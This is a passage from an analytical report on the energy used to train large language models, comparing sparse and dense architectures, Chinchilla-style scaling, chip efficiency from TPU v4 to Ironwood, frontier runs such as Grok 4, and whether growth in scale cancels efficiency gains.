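| Switch Transformer | 179 MWh | 7.2 times | 3.8 times | 1.9 times |

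The last column reflects Google's chips and software, which would have helped a dense model too. On the TPU v3, Switch Transformer used 7.8 picojoules per operation and the dense model T5 used 7.6. Routing tokens between experts had little effect on the energy used per operation, so in this case reducing computation also reduced energy use.

Even the factor of 24 does not isolate the effect of the architecture, because GShard only translates 100 languages into English, a much narrower job than GPT-3's. A small dense translation model would also have needed far less computation than GPT-3.

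Lepikhin and colleagues provide a fairer test. They compared GShard with a dense translation model of 2.3 billion parameters, which Google had trained on the same type of chip:

| | Time on 2,048 TPU v3 cores | Total | Gain in translation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 2.3 billion parameters | 6 weeks | 235.5 core-years | 6.1 points |
| Sparse, 600 billion parameters | 4 days | 22 core-years | 13.5 points |

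Quality here is the improvement in BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one, over separate models for each language. The dense model took 10.7 times as much chip time as the sparse model and translated much less well. If the chips drew the same power in both cases, the dense model would have used about 260 MWh. Google used different software to divide the dense model among the chips, which may account for some of the difference. Still, this is good evidence for a roughly tenfold saving in multilingual translation, where a model has to store a great deal of separate knowledge.

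However, a huge total parameter count does not guarantee quality. On TriviaQA, a set of factual quiz questions, *GLaM* reports scores of 47.5% for Switch Transformer, tuned for the task, and 75.8% for the GLaM model, given a single example. The GLaM model has fewer parameters in total than Switch Transformer but uses 64 times as many per token.

### How much of GLaM's saving came from newer chips

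GLaM is a better match for GPT-3, since both are general models. Training GLaM on 600 billion tokens took 456 MWh, and training GPT-3 took 2.8 times as much. GLaM's average scores over 29 tasks were higher, at 62.7 against 56.9 with no examples in the prompt and 68.1 against 65.2 with several. *GLaM* attributes the lower energy use to the model's sparse design, the TPU v4 and Google's software, but does not say how much each contributed.

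The compute rule makes it possible to separate them. GLaM uses 96.6 billion parameters per token, a little over half as many as GPT-3, but Google trained it on twice as many tokens:

6 × 96.6 billion × 600 billion = 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP

Training the sparse model took about 10% more computation than GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ operations, so the whole 2.8-fold energy saving came from chips and software that used less energy per operation (4.7 picojoules against 14.8). The sparse design contributed the higher scores in this comparison.

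GLaM matched GPT-3 or did slightly better earlier in the same training run, after 280 billion tokens. By then, Google's 1,024 chips had run for 574 hours and used 213 MWh, a sixth of the energy used to train GPT-3.

| GLaM relative to GPT-3 | After 280 billion tokens | After 600 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | about equal | higher |
| Saving in energy | 6.0 times | 2.8 times |
| From less computation | 1.9 times | none (10% more) |
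| From less energy per operation | 3.1 times | 3.1 times |

At equal quality, then, GLaM needed about half the computation, and the newer hardware and software saved more than the design did.

Some of the 1.9 may come from better training text, because GLaM and GPT-3 learned from different collections. A smaller GLaM did consistently better when Google filtered its training web pages for quality. Google also trained dense models on GLaM's data, which removes that difference. With similar compute per token, the sparse models did better on tasks that require writing an answer. On tasks that require choosing an answer, the two kinds were about equal at small sizes, and the sparse models did better at larger ones.

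### GLaM against PaLM

Training PaLM took about 3,500 MWh, 7.7 times as much as GLaM's 456 MWh. Google trained both models on the same generation of chip, so newer hardware cannot explain the difference.

| | GLaM | PaLM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.2 trillion | 540 billion | 0.45 |
| Active parameters | 96.6 billion | 540 billion | 5.6 |
| Training tokens | 600 billion | 780 billion | 1.3 |
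| Training compute | 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7.3 |
| Energy per operation | 4.7 picojoules | 5.0 picojoules | 1.06 |
| Training energy | 456 MWh | about 3,500 MWh | 7.7 |

The model with fewer total parameters took far more energy to train. Nearly all of the difference comes from computation, mostly because that model uses more parameters for each token.

The extra energy did produce better results. Narang and Chowdhery, announcing PaLM, reported that it beat earlier large models, including GLaM, on 28 of 29 English-language tasks when shown a few examples. The factor of 7.7 therefore compares the energy used to train two models of unequal quality. To measure the saving from sparsity, Google would have had to train a sparse model until it matched PaLM, and it has not published such an experiment. If sparsity halves the computation at equal quality, as the comparison with GPT-3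 suggests, a sparse model as good as PaLM would have taken about 1,750 MWh to train. That is a rough guess, since the twofold saving comes from a smaller pair of models with different training data.

The two energy totals may also differ in whether they count time lost to interruptions. GLaM's 456 MWh for 600 billion tokens is exactly its 213 MWh for 280 billion tokens scaled up, so it may leave out interruptions, which PaLM's total includes. Without lost time, PaLM used about 2,330 MWh, or 3.3 picojoules per operation. PaLM would then have used about 5 times as much energy as GLaM in total, but GLaM would have used 40% more per operation. Such a penalty is plausible for a sparse model, because its chips spend time exchanging tokens.

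### A smaller model on more text

Developers can also save computation without changing the architecture, by better balancing the number of parameters against the amount of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues showed this with Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same amount of compute. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%.

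They describe the loss as a sum of three terms:

loss = floor + A ÷ parameters^α + B ÷ tokens^β

The floor is the part of text that no model could predict. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more tokens. With a fixed compute budget, a developer can only add parameters by removing tokens, so making a model too large raises the third term more than it lowers the second. To find the best size, Hoffmann and colleagues took nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes at each one. At each budget, the loss fell as models got larger, reached a minimum at the best size, and then rose. Two other methods gave similar answers.

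Extending the results to larger budgets gives the compute at which each size is the best choice:

| Parameters | Training compute | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 67 billion | 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.5 trillion |
| 175 billion | 3.85 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.7 trillion |
| 520 billion | 3.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 11.0 trillion |

PaLM's 2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP falls between the first two rows. Interpolating gives a best size for that much compute of about 140 billion parameters, smaller than GPT-3, trained on about 3 trillion tokens. By this estimate PaLM was nearly four times the best size. For a model of nearly PaLM's size to be the best choice, training would have needed almost 14 times as much compute, which would have used about 48,000 MWh at PaLM's energy per operation.

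Training the 140-billion-parameter model would have used about as much electricity as training PaLM, but it would have produced a better model that needs about a quarter of the arithmetic for every query. Training would have used less energy only if the developer had stopped once the model was as good as PaLM. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that rebalancing cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 3.7 at a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and by more at larger budgets. This estimate assumes that developers had followed the older advice exactly, which is uncertain for many models.

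Google could hardly have used this result for PaLM. Hoffmann and colleagues published it only about a week before Google announced the model, and training had taken 64 days. Google would also have needed almost four times as much text. The estimate rests on only two large runs, Gopher and Chinchilla, and on an extrapolation from models of at most 16 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curve in their data, which suggests the best model size for a large budget may be even smaller than their table indicates.

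*Agentic Large Language Models* points out that Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects billions of queries may prefer an even smaller model trained for much longer. The Allen Institute trained its larger Olmo 3 model on nearly 190 tokens per parameter. This takes more training energy than Chinchilla's ratio would for the same quality, but the model uses less energy per answer.

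### Sparse models since DeepSeek-V3

Sparse designs were unusual for language models in 2021. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (June 2026) calls them the main way to give a commercial model more capacity without a matching rise in the cost of running it. Many of the leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are sparse. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion per token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from the same year, has 117 billion and uses about 5 billion. These models use 3–4% of their parameters for each token, compared with 8% in GLaM.

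DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is the best-documented example. Most of its layers have 256 small experts, of which each token uses eight, and one shared expert that every token uses. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens and reports the chip-hours on Nvidia's H800:

| Stage | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2.664 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 0.119 million |
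| Post-training | 0.005 million |
| Total | 2.788 million |

The compute rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 30% more than PaLM. At the H800's rated 700 watts, the pretraining chips would have used 1,860 MWh. Cooling and the rest of the servers would bring that to 2,000 MWh if the calculation adds only a PUE of 1.1, or 3,900 MWh if it uses the full multiplier for Olmo 3. DeepSeek's model scores 88.5% on MMLU and took roughly as much energy to train as PaLM.

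*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Training Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3, on H100s, which are slightly better than the chips DeepSeek used. Llama performed about as well or worse. It also uses 11 times as many parameters per token, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, about 15 trillion tokens. The difference in parameters used per token is therefore enough to explain the difference in chip-hours.

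*Rethinking LLM Advancement* mentions that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. The chip-hours are at least plausible. They imply about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, roughly a third of the H800's peak for 16-bit arithmetic, and DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster. A bigger problem for the comparison is that the hours exclude DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments. They also exclude the training of R1, another DeepSeek model, which produced reasoning examples used to improve the finished model. Different training data could also account for part of the similarity in quality. The elevenfold gap is a real difference between two final runs, but it probably overstates what sparsity alone would save.

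Sparsity could save less energy when developers run out of fresh text and have to repeat it. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compares dense models with mixtures of experts that have the same number of active parameters, up to about a billion, and finds that the mixtures of experts overfit more on repeated data. A model overfits when it memorises the training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text.

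### Whether the gains appear only at large scale

Estimates of overall progress are much larger than the savings in any of these comparisons. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) analysed hundreds of published models and concluded that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. If that held for models of every size, a developer in 2023 could have matched a 2012 model using almost none of its training energy.

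Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual improvements behind that number. They took a small Transformer, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, the LSTM, but the combined changes produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. Adding estimates from other work for sparse designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000.

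They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes and found that the gap widened with scale. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. For a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, they accounted for a 3,360-fold gain:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Does it grow with scale? |
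|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 | yes |
| From the older scaling advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | yes |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | no |

The first two rows make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. With only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring to hardware in ten years.

On this account, a better algorithm does little for someone who trains small models, and a company gets the full benefit only by using more compute. GPT-3 and PaLM are both dense Transformers, so both already include the largest gain in the table. For mixture of experts, Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant factor of two, taken from other studies. That is close to the factor of 1.9 between GLaM and GPT-3 at equal quality. It is less certain that the factor stays constant. GLaM's advantage grew with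 size on some tasks, but Hoffmann and colleagues cite a study in which the benefit shrank for very large models. They think the study's fixed amount of training text may have hidden part of the gain.

The main weakness of the work is its small scale. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about one 6,000th as many as GPT-3, so the factor of 352 comes from extending a curve far beyond the data. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a small error in the LSTM's slope would change that factor considerably, and that better settings might have improved the LSTM. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also looked for changes in slope and found their effect negligible, but it inferred this from published results instead of controlled training runs. The new experiments are more direct evidence that slopes differ, but weak evidence for the exact size of the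 gain at large scale. They also measure operations, not electricity, so they miss improvements such as FlashAttention, a way of computing attention that saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large models but suggests another possible reason. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their employers were building large models. If so, small models could have improved much faster had developers put the same effort into them, and the dependence on scale would be partly a result of the industry's choices.

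## Training energy of the largest models since PaLM

xAI used an estimated 310,000 MWh to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. That is about 90 times the energy used to train PaLM, for about 200 times the compute. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The energy figure for Grok 4 is much less certain than PaLM's because Google published chip-hours and measured power for PaLM, while outsiders had to estimate both for Grok 4.

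None of the totals below comes directly from a developer:

| Model | Training compute | Training energy | Multiple of PaLM | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (April 2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about 3,500 MWh | 1 | Calculated from disclosed chip-hours and measured power |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 29,000–46,000 MWh | 8–13 | Outside estimate of power, assumed length of run |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 22,000–39,000 MWh | 6–11 | Calculated from disclosed chip-hours and rated power |
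| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2,000–3,900 MWh | 0.6–1.1 | Calculated from disclosed chip-hours and rated power |
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 220,000 MWh | 60 | Scaled down from the estimate for Grok 4 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 310,000 MWh | 90 | Outside estimate of chip-hours and power |

The compute figures for GPT-4 and both Grok models are Epoch AI's estimates. The energy figure for Grok 3 is based on the assumption that the model used as much energy per operation as Grok 4.

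### Llama 3.1 405B, from chip-hours to energy

Meta reported the chip-hours for Llama 3.1 in its model card, the fact sheet released with the model, which Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces. Training the largest version took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, each rated at 700 watts.

30.84 million chip-hours × 700 watts = 21,588 MWh

According to the card, the 700 watts is the peak power of each chip "adjusted for power usage efficiency", but 700 watts is the chip's unadjusted rating. The adjustment may instead be included in the emissions, which Meta reports as 8,930 tonnes of CO2 equivalent by the location-based method. If Meta used the same US average as for the first LLaMA models, 0.385 kg per kWh, those emissions correspond to about 23,200 MWh, which is the chips' energy multiplied by a PUE of 1.07.

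Either total leaves out the processors, memory and network equipment around the chips, which PaLM's 378.5 watts per chip includes. In its estimate for Grok 4, Epoch AI multiplies the H100's rated power by 2.03 for this equipment and by a PUE of 1.2. It then takes three-quarters of the result, because average power during training is typically about three-quarters of the peak. The same factors give a much larger total for Llama:

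21,588 MWh × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 = 39,400 MWh

With a PUE of 1.07 instead of 1.2, the total is about 35,000 MWh, or ten times PaLM's. This is probably the fairest comparison, since both figures cover whole servers, but the factors of 2.03 and 0.75 are general estimates, not measurements of Meta's cluster. If only the chips are counted, Llama used about six times as much energy as PaLM.

Llama used 15 times as much compute as PaLM, so by the fairer count its energy per operation was about a third lower, at 3.3 picojoules compared with 5.0. Each H100 averaged about 340 trillion useful operations a second, four times as many as each TPU v4 in the PaLM run, but it also drew nearly three times as much power, including its share of the server's power.

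Meta also trained two smaller versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which added 27% to the chip-hours. Emissions for all three total 11,390 tonnes by the location-based method and zero by the market-based method. *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*, by the Hugging Face user mrchrisadams, quotes the card's explanation for the zero, which is that Meta matches all its electricity use with renewable energy.

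### Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4

For Grok 4, Epoch AI had to estimate the chip-hours too. It put the total at 246 million H100-hours, based on what was known about Grok 3's training and on assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up.

246 million chip-hours × 700 watts = 172,000 MWh

172,000 MWh × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 = about 315,000 MWh

Epoch AI rounds this to 310,000 MWh. It warns of significant uncertainty because the chip-hours and compute are based largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. It gives no range for the energy, but changing one input at a time gives some idea of the error. In their study of Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues used a factor of 1.74 from Epoch AI to account for the rest of the server. Using that factor instead of 2.03 lowers Grok 4's total to about 270,000 MWh.

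The speed of the chips matters more. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by 246 million chip-hours gives about 565 trillion operations a second per chip, 1.65 times the speed of Meta's chips when training Llama. xAI may have kept its chips busier or done some of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic. If its chips ran at the same speed as Meta's, the same compute would have taken about 510,000 MWh. A range of roughly 270,000 to 510,000 MWh, or 75 to 150 times PaLM, allows for both uncertainties, but not for an error in the compute estimate.

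The same total can look large or small depending on the comparison. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an overview for Epoch AI, compares Grok 4's training with a year's energy for a town of 4,000 Americans. That figure is the residents' share of all the energy the country consumes, including petrol, heating fuel and industry. The same 310,000 MWh would supply household electricity to about 29,000 American homes for a year.

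The emissions estimates differ by a factor of two. Epoch AI assumes that gas turbines supplied the power, at 0.49 kg per kWh, and gets 154,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives 72,816 tonnes. The lower figure may leave out the servers and cooling, since it almost exactly matches the chips' 172,000 MWh multiplied by about 0.42 kg per kWh, which is close to the American average.

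Electricity was a small part of the run's estimated $490 million cost. At the 8 to 20 cents per kWh that Epoch AI assumes, 310,000 MWh would cost $25 million to $62 million.

### What the leading developers withhold

Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. None of the three has published the training energy of its newest models either. Without chip-hours, or at least the number of chips and the length of the run, outsiders cannot calculate the training energy of these models as they can for Llama.

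GPT-4's training energy can be estimated only roughly. Epoch AI estimates that the training drew 19 megawatts, which amounts to about 29,000 MWh if the run lasted 64 days, as PaLM's did, or about 46,000 MWh if it lasted 100 days. The true figure could lie outside this range because the power estimate is also uncertain. Epoch AI lists 4.8 megawatts for GPT-3, about a third higher than the 3.6 or so derived from measured chip power, and 2.0 megawatts for PaLM, about a fifth lower than the 2.6 or so derived the same way. Stanford HAI's estimate of 5,184 tonnes of CO2 equivalent for GPT-4's training corresponds to only about 12,000 MWh at the average carbon intensity of US electricity.

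Some developers publish carbon figures that are of little use for estimating training energy. The French company Mistral reports 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent for its model Mistral Large 2, in a life cycle study quoted by Willison and reviewed by two outside consultancies. That is more than twice Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 405B, but it includes 18 months of use as well as training, so readers cannot work out the training energy from it.

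The public record of energy use for the very largest models effectively stops in 2025. Ostrovsky's overview, from July 2026, still uses Grok 4 as its example. Poleg's chart *Frontier training power draw*, based on Epoch AI's database, puts the highest power draw of any training run as of August 2026 at just over 100 megawatts, about 20 times GPT-3's. Grok 3 had already reached that level in February 2025.

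Developers may have kept larger training runs secret, or they may have used their computers for other work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in an AI newsletter, supports the second explanation. It reports that the big companies use a great deal of compute on experiments to find better training methods before committing to a long run. It adds that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. That would give other companies a reason not to train larger models. But the article discusses models from 2025, and companies that withhold their figures could have trained much larger models since.

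### Compute grows five times a year and power twice

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November 2026, finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI estimates from 45 leading models released since 2010 that the power needed for a training run has grown more slowly, by a factor of 2.1 a year (interval 1.9 to 2.2), doubling about every 11 months. In July 2026, Ostrovsky reported that power was still roughly doubling each year.

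Stanford HAI also finds that models have grown faster than chip efficiency has improved, but it uses Epoch AI's data, so it does not independently confirm the finding.

The two rates fit together as follows:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in length of run)

If compute grows 5 times a year and power 2.1 times, efficiency and longer runs together must account for a factor of about 2.4 a year. Two analyses by Epoch AI give estimates of the parts:

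| Source of the difference | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| More operations per watt from better chips | 1.26–1.40 times |
| Less precise arithmetic | about 1.23 times |
| Longer training runs | 1.26–1.50 times |
| Combined | 2.0–2.6 times |

Less precise arithmetic stores each number in fewer bits, such as 16 or 8 instead of 32, so each operation needs less circuitry and moves less data. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI chips improve by 40% a year, and a broader set of chips by 26%.

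The first two sources save energy, but longer runs only spread it over more days. Training energy has therefore grown faster than power:

growth in energy = growth in power × growth in length of run

Each year, power grows 2.1 times and training runs lengthen by 26–50%, so training energy grows about 2.6 to 3.2 times. Growth between individual models falls within this range. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025, training energy rose about 240-fold, or 2.9 times a year. At that rate, energy doubles every eight months, while power takes nearly a year to double. Compute rose about 1,600-fold over the same period, so energy per operation fell from 14.8 picojoules to about 2.2.

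Measuring from PaLM instead of GPT-3 raises the growth in training energy to a factor of about 4 per year. PaLM's run drew less power than GPT-3's probably did, which makes later models look larger. A rate calculated from two models can change considerably depending on which model comes first, so the trend fitted to 45 models is more reliable.

Training runs cannot keep getting longer at the same rate. Many already last more than 100 days, and a developer who spends a year on one model risks finishing with outdated methods. Epoch AI calculates that longer training has contributed about a third of the growth in scale since 2018, and suggests that runs could stop getting longer around 2027. Developers would then have to accept slower growth in compute or use more chips at once, which would make power demand grow faster.

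Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, forecast that the largest training runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. A 100-day run at 4 gigawatts would use 9.6 million MWh, about 30 times as much as training Grok 4 used and nearly as much as all of Microsoft used in 2020. The forecast extrapolates from past trends and does not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power.

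### Chips since the TPU v4

Google has published the electricity its chips use per operation in everyday service. Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, measured power and completed operations across the company's data centres:

| Chip | In use since | kWh per 10¹⁸ FLOP | Picojoules per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 2020 | 1.93 | 6.9 |
| TPU v5e | 2023 | 2.16 | 7.8 |
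| TPU v5p | 2023 | 1.65 | 5.9 |
| TPU v6e | 2024 | 0.86 | 3.1 |

These figures are averages over all the work the chips do, including answering queries, and over their idle time. A large training run usually uses less energy per operation. PaLM used 5.0 picojoules per operation on the TPU v4, even counting its lost time, compared with the chip's average of 6.9.

The TPU v5e shows the difference between rated and actual efficiency. Stanford HAI lists it among the most efficient chips by peak speed per watt, but in Google's measurements it used more energy per operation than the older TPU v4. Google built it as a cheaper chip for a wide range of jobs, and at first ran it at lower utilisation. By January 2026 its average utilisation had risen by 72%, and its emissions per operation had fallen by 43% in 15 months, with no change to the chip itself.

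The latest figures, from April 2026, are for Ironwood. The 3.7-fold improvement over the TPU v5p that Huang and Patterson report is in greenhouse gas per operation, not energy:

carbon per operation = energy per operation × carbon intensity + manufacturing emissions per operation

Buying clean power therefore also improves the measure. In 2023, Google's electricity had an average carbon intensity of 0.366 kg per kWh by the location-based method and 0.135 by the market-based method. Counting Google's clean power purchases thus cuts the operational part of the measure by 63%, without any change to the chips. Huang and Patterson use the market-based method for their headline figure.

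Their footnotes make it possible to calculate the energy saving. By the location-based method, the electricity for 10¹⁸ operations causes 793 grams of CO2 equivalent on the TPU v4, 712 on the TPU v5p and 195 on Ironwood. Google applied the same company-wide carbon intensity to all three chips, so these emissions are proportional to energy use. Per operation, the TPU v5p uses about 3.7 times as much energy as Ironwood, and the TPU v4 about 4.1 times as much.

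The carbon and energy improvements are nearly equal here because manufacturing emissions per operation fell by a similar factor, from 58 grams to about 17. The two improvements will not always match, since manufacturing makes up 23% of Ironwood's carbon per operation by the market-based method, and further savings in electricity would therefore have a smaller effect on the total.

If Google's carbon intensity was still close to its 2023 value, Ironwood uses about 1.9 picojoules per operation. The same amount of computation as PaLM's training would then take about 1,350 MWh instead of 3,500. Part of this gain arises because Schneider and colleagues count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, although it takes less energy. Huang and Patterson name heavy use of 8-bit arithmetic as one reason for the improvement. A developer who needs 16-bit arithmetic throughout would probably save less.

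Ironwood's fourfold advantage over the TPU v4 took about five years of chip design, and part of it comes from less precise arithmetic. Training compute grows fivefold in a single year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* compares demand for compute with chip improvement of 40% a year and finds that demand has been growing faster.

### Data centres of about a gigawatt

In September 2026, the largest AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimated its IT power, the capacity available to computing equipment, excluding cooling, at 946 megawatts. At full load, Colossus 2 would take about four hours to use as much electricity as PaLM's whole training run, and two weeks to use as much as Grok 4's. Epoch AI reports that the AI supercomputer with the highest power capacity in January 2019 was Summit, at a US national laboratory,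 with 13 megawatts.

By November, New Carlisle, a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, had moved ahead with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The two sites differ by only 10%, so their order is uncertain.

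Colossus 2 still has the most computing capacity, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, with about 630 watts of IT power for each H100 equivalent. In February 2025, its predecessor, Colossus 1, had 278 megawatts for the equivalent of 200,000 H100s, or 1,390 watts each. Colossus 2 therefore gets about 2.2 times as much computing from each watt. Since mid-2024, the single-site record for power has doubled every ten months, while Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. These rates imply that computing per watt improves by about 43% a year, close to the 40% for leading chips.

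Sites of this size could power a much larger training run than Grok 4's. If training energy had kept growing threefold each year, the largest run of November 2026 would have used about 1.3 million MWh, which Colossus 2 could deliver in two months at full load. Nobody has published evidence of such a run.

A site's capacity is a poor substitute for that evidence. Data centres do not always run at full load, and their owners divide them among many jobs and customers. SpaceXAI, for example, shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the software company Cursor. When xAI released Grok 3, Colossus 1 had a capacity of 278 megawatts, but the training run had drawn an estimated 110 megawatts. A run can also use more power than any one site can supply, because developers can link several sites by fibre-optic cable. Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one campus.

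## Whether scale cancels the gains in efficiency

Training PaLM took a third as much energy per operation as training GPT-3, but 2.7 times as much energy in total. Critics conclude that scale cancels efficiency, which can mean three different things:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Energy per run: each leading model takes more energy to train than the last, although each operation takes less | Training energy and compute for successive models |
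| Total energy: companies, or the world, use more electricity for AI each year, although computing is becoming more efficient | Metered totals, divided by purpose |
| Rebound: the efficiency gains themselves cause some or all of the growth | An estimate of how much computing people would have done without the gains |

There is strong evidence that energy per run has risen. Total energy has risen too, although company totals rarely separate AI from other computing. The evidence for a rebound is mostly indirect.

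### GPT-3 and PaLM against two baselines

The energy per operation shows what each training run would have used with the other's efficiency.

GPT-3's computation at PaLM's efficiency: 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP × 5.0 picojoules = about 440 MWh

PaLM's computation at GPT-3's efficiency: 2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP × 14.8 picojoules = about 10,400 MWh

| | At GPT-3's efficiency | At PaLM's efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's computation | 1,287 MWh (actual) | about 440 MWh |
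| PaLM's computation | about 10,400 MWh | about 3,500 MWh (actual) |

Greater efficiency cuts the energy by two-thirds across either row of the table, while greater scale multiplies it by eight down either column. The two actual runs are in opposite corners, so the difference between them combines both effects.

Training PaLM took about 2,200 MWh more than the 1,287 MWh used for GPT-3, but 6,900 MWh less than the 10,400 MWh that a model of PaLM's size would have needed on the older chips. A critic of Google can therefore report an increase and a defender a saving, both with correct arithmetic. The comparison with GPT-3 shows whether consumption rose, because OpenAI did use the 1,287 MWh. The saving is more than five times GPT-3's entire training energy, but it is real only if Google would otherwise have trained a model of PaLM's size on the older chips.

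Google might not have trained PaLM if its chips had been only as fast as OpenAI's V100s. At that speed, training would have taken 28.6 million chip-hours, or 194 days on 6,144 chips. Google could have waited or used more chips, but it might also have settled for a smaller model.

The 440 MWh is hypothetical too. It means that by 2022 a developer content with GPT-3's scale could have trained such a model with about 850 MWh less energy. A company that expected larger models to be better had little reason to repeat GPT-3, but the claim that Google used up this saving assumes that it would otherwise have done so.

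At PaLM's efficiency, the 1,287 MWh used to train GPT-3 would be enough for 9.3 × 10²³ FLOP, three times GPT-3's training compute. That is the break-even point, above which training takes more electricity than GPT-3's did. PaLM used eight times GPT-3's compute. If the calculation leaves out the time PaLM lost to interruptions, the break-even point rises to 4.5 times, still well below eight.

### Energy per run across 234 models

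Morand and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger sample. They estimated the training energy of 234 models in Epoch AI's database, and it grew exponentially between 2013 and 2025. For 131 of the models, they calculated total chip time by multiplying the reported training time by the number of chips. For the other 103, they divided the training compute by 27% of the chip's peak speed. Their estimates for individual models can be far off. They put BLOOM at 220 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, compared with published figures of 50–80, because they made the wrong assumptions about where BigScience trained it and what electricity it used. Errors like that are unlikely to create an exponential trend.

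Their explanation of the trend is less convincing. They found that models trained on more efficient chips used more energy, and concluded that developers had mostly used the gains for larger training runs. But chip efficiency and training energy both rose over the period, and any two quantities that rise together will be correlated.

Their measure of software efficiency divides training compute by the number of parameters, on the assumption that better software should lower the result. But for a dense model, the result is six times the number of training tokens, so it rises whenever a developer trains on more text. By this measure, Chinchilla is a quarter as efficient as Gopher, even though it used the same compute and is the better model.

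### The forecast that training's carbon footprint would shrink

In 2022, Patterson and colleagues predicted that the carbon footprint of machine-learning training would stop growing and then fall. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Better models, chips, data centres and sites can cut training energy up to 100-fold and emissions up to 1,000-fold.
2. Improvements of this kind keep coming, so extrapolating from current models overstates future energy use.
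3. At Google, they have already kept machine learning's share of electricity steady while its use grew.
4. If all developers follow the same practices, total emissions from training will level off and then shrink within the decade.

A developer can make some of these savings only once. A company that has moved to a data centre with a PUE of 1.10 can save at most another 9% of its energy by reducing overhead. After the switch from general-purpose processors to machine-learning chips, further gains come only as fast as chip design improves, about 26–40% a year. At the top of Patterson and colleagues' ranges, better chips and data centres together cut energy use by a factor of 10. The training compute of leading models grows fivefold a year, which is enough to cancel that saving in under a year and a half.

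"The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink" cites GLaM as evidence that progress continues, since GLaM outperformed GPT-3 only 18 months later with a fourteenth of the emissions. The paper calls extrapolation from current figures "fraught with peril". Extrapolating from GLaM would have been just as risky, since training PaLM emitted 271 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, about seven times as much as training GLaM.

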